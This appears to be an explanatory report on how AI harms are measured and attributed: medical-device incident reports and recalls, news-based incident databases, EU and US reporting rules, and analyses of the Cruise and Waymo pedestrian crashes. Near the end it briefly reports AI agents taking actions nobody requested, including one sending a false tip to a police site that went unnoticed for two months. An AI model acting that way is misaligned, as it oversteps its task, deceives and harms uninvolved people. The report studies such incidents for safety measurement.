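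According to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), 16% of 266 reports on machine-learning devices described actual harm. The figure comes from a study by David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and colleagues at Macquarie University, who read reports from January 2015 to October 2021. Of the 43 reports of harm, 23 described extra X-ray exposure, mostly because a scan had to be repeated. Two reports described deaths. Most of the 266 reports concerned problems with the data going into the device, such as faulty images, and only 25 were mainly about errors by the algorithm.

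The 16% is a share of reports, so it doesn't measure a patient's chance of being harmed. It would fall if manufacturers reported more harmless malfunctions. The study also found that 56% of reports about mistakes in using a device described harm, compared with 13% of reports about faults in the device itself. The same caution applies here, because manufacturers have to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody but may never hear about a user's harmless mistake.

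Researchers also disagree about how many reports there are, because MAUDE doesn't identify devices that use AI and each team has to compile its own list and search for the names. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, covering 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 devices may be safe, little used, or failing without anyone noticing. Some manufacturers can also combine similar malfunctions in one summary report, so a single report can cover several events.

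Some failures can't be detected from any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The model is badly wrong, but no individual result is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Similarly, no single report would have shown that Epic's first sepsis model missed most cases at the University of Michigan, because each patient it missed would have looked like one whom staff had diagnosed in the usual way.

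### Recalls

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation. The count of 43 comes from a dataset that Windecker and colleagues published in 2025. In a separate study described by MedTech Dive, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted 60 recalled devices out of 950 authorised by November 2024. Those 60 devices had 182 recall events, about three each.

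| Feature | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information on clinical studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Ren and colleagues also estimated how each feature related to the hazard of recall, which is the rate of recall among devices not yet recalled. After adjusting for the other features, they found that the hazard was 4.45 times as high for devices that combined software with hardware (interval 1.92 to 10.66). This may have little to do with AI, since hardware adds parts that can break.

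The evidence on clinical studies is weaker, although the paper presents it as a main finding. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues used a fairly loose standard, counting a feature as a risk factor if their model gave at least an 80% probability that it raised the hazard.

They also found more recalls among devices with reported problems in how people used them (hazard ratio 3.33, interval 0.97 to 10.71), and among those that appeared only in European safety notices (4.28, interval 1.01 to 13.10). The second result is partly circular, because manufacturers issue these notices to announce corrective actions, which include recalls. The analysis also didn't distinguish problems reported before a recall from those reported after it, so it can't show that reports predict recalls. The researchers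 found no matching entry in MAUDE or the European notices for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

A recall is a poor measure of harm because it records a company's decision to correct or withdraw a product. The correction may be a software update for a fault that never hurt anyone, and a careful company may make more corrections than a careless one. If nobody notices a dangerous fault, there is no recall. Recall counts also don't reflect how widely a device is used, so recalling a device used in one clinic counts as much as recalling one used in a thousand hospitals.

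### Disproportionality analysis

Drug regulators also receive reports without knowing how many people took the drug. They partly compensate for this with disproportionality analysis, which tests whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. The example below applies it to a hypothetical heart monitor.

| | Reports of a missed heart attack | All other reports |
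|---|---|---|
| Monitor X | a = 12 | b = 88 |
| Other heart monitors | c = 60 | d = 1,940 |

The reporting odds ratio is

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (12 × 1,940) / (88 × 60) = 4.4

The standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), which gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 2.3 to 8.5. *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS*, a study of drug reports, counts a signal if there are at least three reports of the event and the interval lies entirely above 1. Monitor X's reports meet both conditions. *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* adds a second test, that the proportional reporting ratio must be at least 2. For Monitor X, that ratio is 12% divided by 3%, or 4. According to the same study, no standard is universally accepted. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data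 Mining* (2026) covers more elaborate methods.

The ratio is useful because some reporting differences cancel out. If the maker of Monitor X reported every kind of problem twice as often, a and b would both double and the ratio would stay at 4.4. But the ratio would also stay the same if the monitor became twice as dangerous in every way. And if the maker fixed most of the other faults, so that b fell from 88 to 20, the ratio would rise to 19.4 even though the monitor missed no more heart attacks than before. *Exploring Connections Between Weight‐Loss Medications and Thyroid Cancer* describes the method as an early warning system that doesn't measure absolute risk or establish cause.

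For AI devices, the method suits only a few widely used types, because most devices have no reports. If analysts compared one AI device with all the others in the data of Babic and colleagues, they would mostly be comparing it with a bacteria identifier and a glucose meter. It would be better to compare AI and conventional versions of the same kind of device, but MAUDE doesn't record which devices use AI. Reports on one device may also cover several versions of its software. Publicity can still distort the ratio if it prompts people to report one particular problem. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* calls this "stimulated reporting" and lists it among MAUDE's limitations.

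### Databases built from the news

Outside medicine and driving, much of the public record of AI incidents comes from news stories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three databases that define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near misses, the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm, and AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

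How incidents are counted can greatly affect the apparent trend. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries summarised statistics about many people, so the estimated number of cases behind the entries rose from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77, but removing duplicates and general stories left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Depending on the count, the increase was anywhere from threefold to about five-thousandfold.

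News databases are also a poor guide to how well companies monitor their own systems. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, analysed 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that companies' internal monitoring had detected only 5%. Problems that companies catch and fix early may never make the news, so the true share they detect could be much higher.

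The study also reports at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring requirement in 87.5% of internally detected incidents, compared with 5.3% of the others. But its software rated compliance partly by how the incident was detected, which makes a large difference almost inevitable. The software also searched incident reports for words related to monitoring, so it could miss monitoring that journalists didn't mention.

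### Growing use or growing danger

Two proposals from 2026 try to distinguish increased use from increased danger. Mengesha and colleagues estimate the amount of harm and the amount of use in each of two periods, then calculate whether harm per use has risen or fallen. They call the trend "escalating" if use and harm per use are both rising, "mitigating" if use is rising but harm per use is falling, "concentrating" if use is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if both are falling.

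For chatbots and self-harm, they estimated these numbers of conversations in the United States:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Harmful responses rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the trend counts as mitigating even though the number of harmful responses grew by 1.6 million. Counting harmful responses is also a process measure, because a bad response doesn't always lead to an injury. The estimates rely on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT and assume that other companies' chatbots and users behave the same way. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in harm and 1.5 in exposure, the probability that the trend was mitigating was only 59%, with a 10%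 probability that it was escalating and 32% that it fitted no category.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from epidemic surveillance, where officials have to act on incomplete counts. It defines six phases: no known cases, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic without effective controls, endemic with controls, and rare with controls. Its method corrects incident counts for reporting delays, divides them by exposure where possible, and adjusts for media attention before assigning a phase.

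Self-driving cars offer a way to check incident data drawn from the news, because California requires companies to report collisions during testing. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. In the period both sources covered, monthly incidents in the database were barely correlated with the mandatory reports (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month. The phases assigned from the two sources agreed 15% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

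From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the number of incidents in the news stayed about the same while the rate per mile appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, rather than more danger, explains the incidents. But even if the rate had been constant, chance would have produced a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time.

They conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the data as one input. To illustrate, they read the news reports themselves and identified Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They acknowledge that these are changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. They also knew the industry's history beforehand, so the exercise doesn't show that experts could recognise a new phase as it began.

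### When compliance data can support a comparison

Mandatory reports are more complete than news stories, but that doesn't make them suitable for ranking systems. Lin and colleagues argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often treat data collected for oversight as if it were designed for comparison. Their examples include the federal crash order and California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing self-driving cars reported each time the automated driving was switched off and the miles driven. A company could lower its disengagement rate by choosing easier roads. California's motor vehicle department says the reports don't compare companies.

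Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a set of five conditions that must hold before operating data can support a comparative claim. The table applies these conditions to IIHS's comparison of Waymo with human drivers and to MAUDE.

| Condition | IIHS study of Waymo | MAUDE reports on AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome that represents the claim | Police-reportable crashes | Problems that often have nothing to do with the AI |
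| A defined exposure | Driverless miles | Unknown number of uses |
| A defined operating domain | Surface streets in four urban areas | Mixed, with locations usually missing |
| A documented route from event to data | Company reports sorted by three researchers | Legal reporting thresholds, with unknown underreporting |
| Clear data access, comparator and independence | Waymo's mileage, with a human benchmark chosen by outside researchers | Reports mostly by manufacturers, with no comparison group |

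The last condition involves a trade-off, because companies have the best data on their own systems but also an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude companies, since a rigorous comparison is often impossible without their data. They recommend open methods, controlled access for outsiders and independent replication. They also want developers to decide before deployment what to record, because missing exposure data may be impossible to reconstruct later.

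The contract makes assumptions easier to examine, but it doesn't specify how close a match has to be. Both human benchmarks for San Francisco could meet the conditions, yet they give quite different results for Waymo. Someone would still have to judge which area better represents the streets where the cars drive.

### What the law requires, and from when

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must collect data on safety and performance throughout a device's life, and report and investigate serious incidents. They must also look for trends in non-serious incidents, which could reveal a gradual decline that no single report would show.

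Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor performance after release. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and other users must also monitor the systems and keep logs for at least six months. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the device rules already cover deaths and injuries. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so these duties don't apply to them directly.

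The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start later. Under the original timetable, they would apply from August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that prioritises emergency calls, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Under either timetable, the duties don't yet apply to AI medical devices.

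The public may not see much of the data from incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports, and doesn't specify how providers should analyse their monitoring data. Doctors also have to know what to report, but in a survey cited by Cuocolo and colleagues, only 29% of respondents using AI imaging devices felt familiar with the device regulation and its monitoring rules. Cuocolo and colleagues' expert panel recommends that hospitals collect the data through a shared system instead of relying on individual doctors. It also recommends that providers publish each device's baseline accuracy, with its uncertainty, and review performance with users every 6 to 12 months.

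Some US states have begun to require developers of the most advanced AI models to report safety incidents. California's law requires a report within 15 days of a "critical safety incident", or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. Both laws are much narrower than the medical-device rules, and neither requires the reports to be public, though several of these developers already publish accounts of their agents' misbehaviour.

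For medical devices, US law still centres on the individual reports that go into MAUDE. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real-world use, including how to detect a decline over time. The request imposed no new duties on manufacturers. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to a device's training data or conditions of use. They also want results broken down by patient group, which could reveal problems that affect only some patients.

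## Investigating single cases: did the AI system cause the harm?

An incident report shows that an AI system was present when something went wrong. Somebody then has to decide whether, and how far, the system caused it, which is called attribution. People who ask whether a system was to blame may mean any of four things:

- Was the system involved?
- Did it contribute?
- Would the harm have happened without it?
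- Who is legally at fault?

Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard for a plastic bag, and a driver who is texting hits it from behind. The taxi was involved in the crash, and its braking contributed to it. But traffic had stopped at a red light just ahead, so the texting driver might have hit someone there anyway. A court would probably find the texting driver at fault.

Investigators who ask what would have happened without the system must also choose what to put in its place. An average driver, a careful driver and better software might each have done something different, so people who agree on all the facts of a crash can still disagree about whether the system caused it.

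### Judging contribution from crash reports

When Teoh and colleagues at IIHS compared driverless cars with human drivers, they also used the company reports to judge whether the automated vehicle was the main contributor to each crash. Two of the three researchers again had to agree on the final answer. Among the 159 crashes that a person would or might have reported to the police, they answered yes for 14 and maybe for nine, so automated vehicles were the likely main contributor in 23 crashes, or 14%. The share was 10 of 89 for Waymo and 10 of 50 for Cruise. All ten of Waymo's happened with no human driver in the car. None of its 25 crashes with a test driver counted, perhaps because the drivers took over in time.

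A vehicle can be the main contributor to a crash without running into the other vehicle. In the 53 front-to-rear crashes, the automated vehicle ran into the one ahead only three times, but the researchers judged it the likely main contributor seven times. So in at least four crashes, the likely main contributor was an automated vehicle that had not run into the one ahead, perhaps because it had stopped unexpectedly.

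If every two-vehicle crash has one main contributor, the average driver is the main contributor in half of theirs. Automated vehicles were the likely main contributor in 15 of 127 two-vehicle crashes, or 12%. Waymo's mileage makes it unlikely that its share is low only because other people hit its cars unusually often. Its vehicles were the likely main contributor in ten crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 0.2 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so if they were the main contributor in half of them, their rate was about 2 per million miles, ten times Waymo's. The comparison is rough because nobody has judged the human crashes in the same way.

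That is also the main reason studies of crash rates count every crash. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers "regardless of who was at fault", as IIHS does. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 crashes. Comparing its ten with those 203 would suggest a 95% reduction, but the 203 include crashes in which someone else ran into a blameless driver. To remove these fairly, researchers would have to judge some 900,000 police-reported crashes by the same standard. Removing them would also lose useful information, because a good driver avoids some of the crashes that other people start, and a car that brakes erratically gets hit more often even if the driver behind is legally at fault.

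### The Cruise crash

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 second by second. Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, worked from two reports commissioned by Cruise, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one on the technical causes. At about 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light changed, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal.

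| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. The Cruise car is doing 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. It has sped up to 13.5 mph, because its software predicts that she will be out of the way in time. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
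| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. It is doing 18.4 mph. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her. |
| +1.8 | The car stops, and a twentieth of a second later starts to pull over with her underneath. |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet. |

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have occurred "but for" the driver of the Nissan. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. According to the technical report, it would not have touched her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. A person who took a second to react would have hit her before reaching the brake. But a cautious driver might have slowed down several seconds earlier, when they saw her stranded in the next lane. The report acknowledges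 that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. Koopman objects that the report keeps changing its standard of comparison, from a superhuman machine to a reasonable person to an immature robot that could not have known better.

The dragging is much easier to attribute. The technical report concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. According to NHTSA (2025), Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and stated that the updated software would have kept the car still. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the car could have waited for a remote operator to confirm that it was safe to move.

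The crash therefore needs separate answers for each of its three stages.

| | Nissan hits her | Cruise car hits her | Cruise car drags her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the Cruise car involved? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did it contribute? | Nothing suggests so | Yes, by braking late | Yes |
| Would this have happened with a person driving the Cruise car? | Yes | Probably, unless the driver was unusually cautious | Almost certainly not |

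The legal outcome doesn't match any of these columns. Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Fortune (2024), which ended her claim without a ruling on fault. Cruise also resolved a criminal charge, but it was for giving NHTSA a false record, not for the driving (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The driver of the Nissan fled. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2024) called "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" an unjustifiably incomplete summary because it leaves that driver out.

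Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, so anyone who used them to judge the car's contribution to the harm would have missed its clearest failure. The later reports may also be too favourable to Cruise. Koopman notes that parts of the technical report are redacted, and recommends assuming that both later reports present the company as favourably as possible.

NHTSA also used the case to look for similar ones. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts between its cars and pedestrians. Five ended in a collision, and three of those involved an injury. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person. The single case led investigators to a fault in how the software behaved after a collision, which a crash rate would not have revealed.

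### The school-zone crash and the simulated driver

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The latest federal findings are preliminary. The National Transportation Safety Board released them in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) and, as of September, had not determined a probable cause.

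Video shows five cars queuing at a stop sign during the morning drop-off. The girl got out of the last one and crossed the road quickly, passing between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The Waymo braked and hit her with its front right corner. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), she reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, although police had said that first responders reported no injuries. Whether this counts as an injury crash could therefore depend on the source.

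Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car hit her at under 6 mph and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so the human driver's impact would have had more than five times the energy. The 14 mph figure comes from a computer model. Waymo doesn't name the model there, but the company has long used one called NIEON (non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict).

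Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe NIEON in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. An analyst marks when something surprising begins, such as a car starting to cross a red light, and when the danger has become clear. A statistical model based on recordings of real drivers then estimates how long an attentive person would take to respond, which is longer when the evidence builds up more slowly. After that delay, the simulated driver brakes with increasing force, reaching a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared in a little over a quarter of a second. The simulation also tests braking while swerving to each side.

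Waymo's researchers ran both NIEON and their own software through 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided ten. Compared with the original crashes, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. A difference of two collisions could easily be chance, but the software had the lower injury risk in every case. NIEON is a demanding standard in one respect, since no real driver is always attentive.

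The comparison is lenient in another respect, because the simulated driver starts with the robotaxi's speed and position from before the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues did this to test reactions separately from caution. If Waymo used the same method for the Santa Monica crash, its simulated attentive driver was also passing a queue of cars outside a school at 17 mph, and the comparison didn't test whether a careful human would have been driving more slowly.

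Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that this misses the point, because a careful driver would have slowed down before the girl appeared. NHTSA opened its own investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution. NHTSA (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The video, as described by the NTSB, suggests that the girl got out at an ordinary queue of cars, but children getting out are a foreseeable hazard there whether the cars are queued or double-parked.

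A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop it completely in the same distance from any speed up to about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). If the car had still been driving at the school zone's 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same place, it would probably have stopped just short of her. However, it was already 8 mph below the limit, and nobody has shown that most people drive past that school any slower. Investigators could find out by measuring the speed of human drivers there at drop-off time.

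Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor model, ReD, which can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and acts before a conflict begins. That could answer Koopman's objection, but the model would first need testing on situations like this one, where a child steps out from behind a car. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), a research paper on the approach behind ReD, compares that approach with human behaviour in only three conflicts, all between vehicles.

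### When a clinician makes the decision

A driverless car carries out its own decisions, and its sensors record what happened. In medicine, an investigator usually also has to find out whether a clinician saw the system's advice, believed it and acted on it, and whether the patient would have done better otherwise.

Drug-safety specialists have long used structured scales to judge whether a drug caused a patient's reaction. The best known, the Naranjo scale of 1981, has ten questions, including whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it eased when the patient stopped, whether it returned when the patient started again, and whether anything else could explain it. The answers add up to a score. A score of 9 or more means that the drug was definitely the cause, and 0 or less means that this is doubtful.

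Such a scale suits AI advice poorly. A patient can stop and restart a drug, but nobody can repeat last month's consultation without the software. The closest equivalent is to run the software again on the same data, which is possible only if the hospital has kept the data and the exact version. Even then, a language model may give a different answer. If it does repeat its advice exactly, the investigator still has to guess what the clinician would have done without it.

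A panel of experts usually makes that guess. In the Penda trial in Nairobi, independent reviewers attributed none of the 31 hospital admissions and deaths to the AI tool. Such panels can be unreliable. The doctors who rated clinical notes in Penda's earlier study often disagreed, even though they were judging only whether care was appropriate. Judging what caused a death is probably harder, because reviewers must also imagine what would have happened under different care.

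More reviewers help. If one reviewer's ratings have reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.25, roughly the level of agreement between Penda's doctors, the average of three reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.50, and the average of nine has a reliability of 0.75. But averaging reduces only random disagreement. If every reviewer knows that the patient died, they may all judge the advice too harshly, and if the notes leave out what the clinician was thinking, they all lack that information.

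Randomised experiments can estimate how often AI advice changes decisions. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite one in which systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Suppose the clinicians were wrong in 30% of cases without the AI and 41.3% with it. Then at least 11.3 of every 41.3 errors, or 27%, would not have happened without the AI, but the experiment can't identify which ones.

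### From model failure to patient harm

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) propose tracing each case through five stages. The example on the right is invented.

| Stage | What an investigator looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | Faults in the data, the design or the software version | The system receives kidney results several hours late |
| AI behaviour | A wrong, missing, unstable or overconfident output | It recommends a full dose of a drug that damages weak kidneys |
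| Human and workflow response | Whether staff checked, ignored, delayed or accepted the output | A doctor near the end of a long shift accepts it |
| Decision or system effect | Changes in tests, treatment, referral or discharge | The patient gets the full dose |
| Downstream harm | Injury, delay, unequal access or loss of privacy | The patient's kidneys fail |

Someone can interrupt this sequence at any stage. A safety review at Penda found harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 visits, but only 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes, and in 118 visits the existing risk to the patient had been fully removed. An investigator who looked only at the output would overestimate the harm and miss the benefit. Even accurate advice can do harm if it sends more patients to a clinic than the clinic can see, so an investigator can't assume that correct output is safe.

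The framework organises an investigation but doesn't establish what would have happened without the AI system. In the invented case, the investigator still has to judge whether the doctor would have checked the kidney results without the recommendation. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe the framework as a tool for tracing events, which may skip or repeat stages. They also propose safeguards for each stage, which they say still need testing.

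Omissions are the hardest failures to investigate. Staff have no reason to report a sepsis alert that never appeared, whereas a car's failure to brake leaves a crash to examine. To find missed alerts, a hospital has to start with the patients who were harmed, such as everyone who died of sepsis, and look up the scores the software gave them in the hours before. The hospital therefore has to store every score, including those too low to raise an alert.

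When the software misses a case, the investigator still has to find out whether the miss made the patient worse off. If staff ignored the lack of an alert, the patient got the same care as without the software, so it caused no harm. But if a nurse took the lack of an alert as reassurance and delayed calling a doctor, the patient would have been better off without the software. The software's log is identical in both cases, so the investigator has to ask the nurse whether the lack of an alert affected the decision.

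### Deaths caused and deaths prevented

Suppose 100 people a year die in crashes in a city where people do all the driving. Driverless cars then replace the human drivers, and the next year 40 people die. Of these, 30 would have died with human drivers too, and the other 10 died in crashes that a human driver would have avoided. The cars have caused 10 deaths and prevented 70.

Investigators who examined all 40 deaths without error would find the ten that the cars caused, but not the 70 people the cars saved, because those people got home safely. A rate study would show 60 fewer deaths, but it would show the same reduction if the cars had caused 30 deaths and prevented 90. The rate shows whether the cars have made the city safer overall, and the investigations show what the manufacturer needs to fix.

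Some would object that the ten matter beyond their effect on the total, because they are different people from the 70. The ten may include pedestrians who never chose to use a driverless car, while some of the 70 would have been drunk drivers killed by their own driving. A surgeon who has saved many patients must still answer for killing one through carelessness, and on this view so must a company. Koopman argues, more practically, that a lower average will not win public acceptance unless the cars also compare well with human drivers in each individual crash.

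The reply is that keeping human drivers also exposes people to risks they did not choose, such as pedestrians hit by drunk drivers. Before the change, nobody knows who will be among the ten or the 70. If the cars lower everyone's risk, everyone has a reason to want them, including those who later turn out to be unlucky.

This reply is persuasive only if the risk falls for each group of road users and not just on average. Researchers can measure this, but the evidence on people outside vehicles is still limited. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of crashes with pedestrians was 0.24 times the human rate, but the interval is wide (0.03 to 1.69) because the estimate rests on a single crash. The data on cyclists are also compatible with Waymo posing a higher risk than human drivers.

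Even if the risk falls for every group, a person hurt by a failure the company could easily have prevented still has a fair complaint. Cruise, for example, could have programmed its car to stay still after hitting someone, whatever its overall crash rate.

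## Systems that can do more than the task they were given

An investigation starts after somebody learns that something went wrong, and running a trial or calculating a crash rate requires a list of harms to count. Such a list is easy to write for a braking system, which can fail only by braking too late, too hard or not at all. Nobody can write one for a system that browses the web, sends messages or talks with millions of people about any subject. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most risk-management standards for AI were written for narrow systems, whereas what a general system can do depends on its context, instructions and tools. The paper also finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse a general system.

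### Harm outside the chosen measure

Even a driverless taxi, which has only one task, can fail in ways that a crash rate doesn't count. In 2026, Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure without a reported injury, so the incident wasn't included in crash rates. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers wouldn't have included a crash there either, because it covers only surface streets.

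Now that the problem is known, researchers could measure it as the share of closures a fleet enters, rather than entries per mile. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million freeway miles, comes across 200 closures and enters six of them. It has entered 3% of the closures, which is the figure road workers would care about. The rate per mile, 0.6 entries per million miles, would make the problem look rare. To judge whether 3% is high, researchers would also need to know how often human drivers enter closures.

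AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can do harm unrelated to the task. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases of their agents doing things nobody had asked for. One agent sent a false tip to a police site, and nobody detected it for two months.

Scoring the agent only on its assigned work would have missed that tip. The people the tip could have hurt, such as someone wrongly suspected of a crime, weren't users of the system, so following up with users would have missed them. By contrast, a trial of AI Consult in Nairobi could follow the patients, because they were the people most likely to be harmed.

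Disclosures like these can't give a rate because they have no denominator. The number of cases also depends on how thoroughly each company searched its records.

### No natural unit of exposure

Miles are an imperfect measure of exposure for cars, but two fleets driving on the same street face roughly the same hazards per mile. Agents' work has no comparable unit. A task may take anywhere from a minute to a whole night, and an agent that can only read files has fewer chances to do harm than one that can send email and spend money. The choice of unit can change which agent looks safer, as in this invented example.

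| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 200 |
| Hours of work | 200 | 400 |
| Unintended actions | 4 | 2 |
| Unintended actions per 100 tasks | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Unintended actions per 100 hours | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Agent A looks safer per task, but Agent B looks safer per hour. The best way to choose between them for a particular task is to give both the same tasks with the same permissions and count unintended actions per task. That comparison would not show how much harm agents do overall, because people will give a more capable agent longer tasks and more permissions.

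OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The second figure is lower despite its broader definition because it counts messages rather than users, and most messages, even from people in crisis, are about something else.

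### What the person would have done otherwise

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week. That number shows how common such conversations were, but not whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely. Many people were in distress before they opened the chat. The number would rise if ChatGPT drove people to despair, but also if more people used it, or if people in despair found it helpful and came back.

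To measure a chatbot's effect on people who talk to it about suicide, researchers need to know what those people would have done without it. Some would have called a helpline or talked to a friend, and some would have told no one. The figures below are for an invented group of 1,000 such people, 35 of whom later attempt suicide.

| Without the chatbot, they would have | Share who would attempt suicide | People, first case | People, second case |
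|---|---|---|---|
| Called a helpline | 2% | 100 | 400 |
| Talked to a friend | 3% | 300 | 400 |
| Told no one | 5% | 600 | 200 |
| Attempts without the chatbot | | 41 | 30 |
| Attempts with the chatbot | | 35 | 35 |

The chatbot prevents six attempts in the first case and adds five in the second, but the company's records would be the same in both. The chatbot's effect may also differ between countries, or between day and night, depending on what other help is available.

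OpenAI also used automated tests to check how its models respond in difficult conversations about self-harm. A new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. This is a process measure, like the ratings of AI Consult's alerts, and it relies on OpenAI's guidelines being good for people in crisis.

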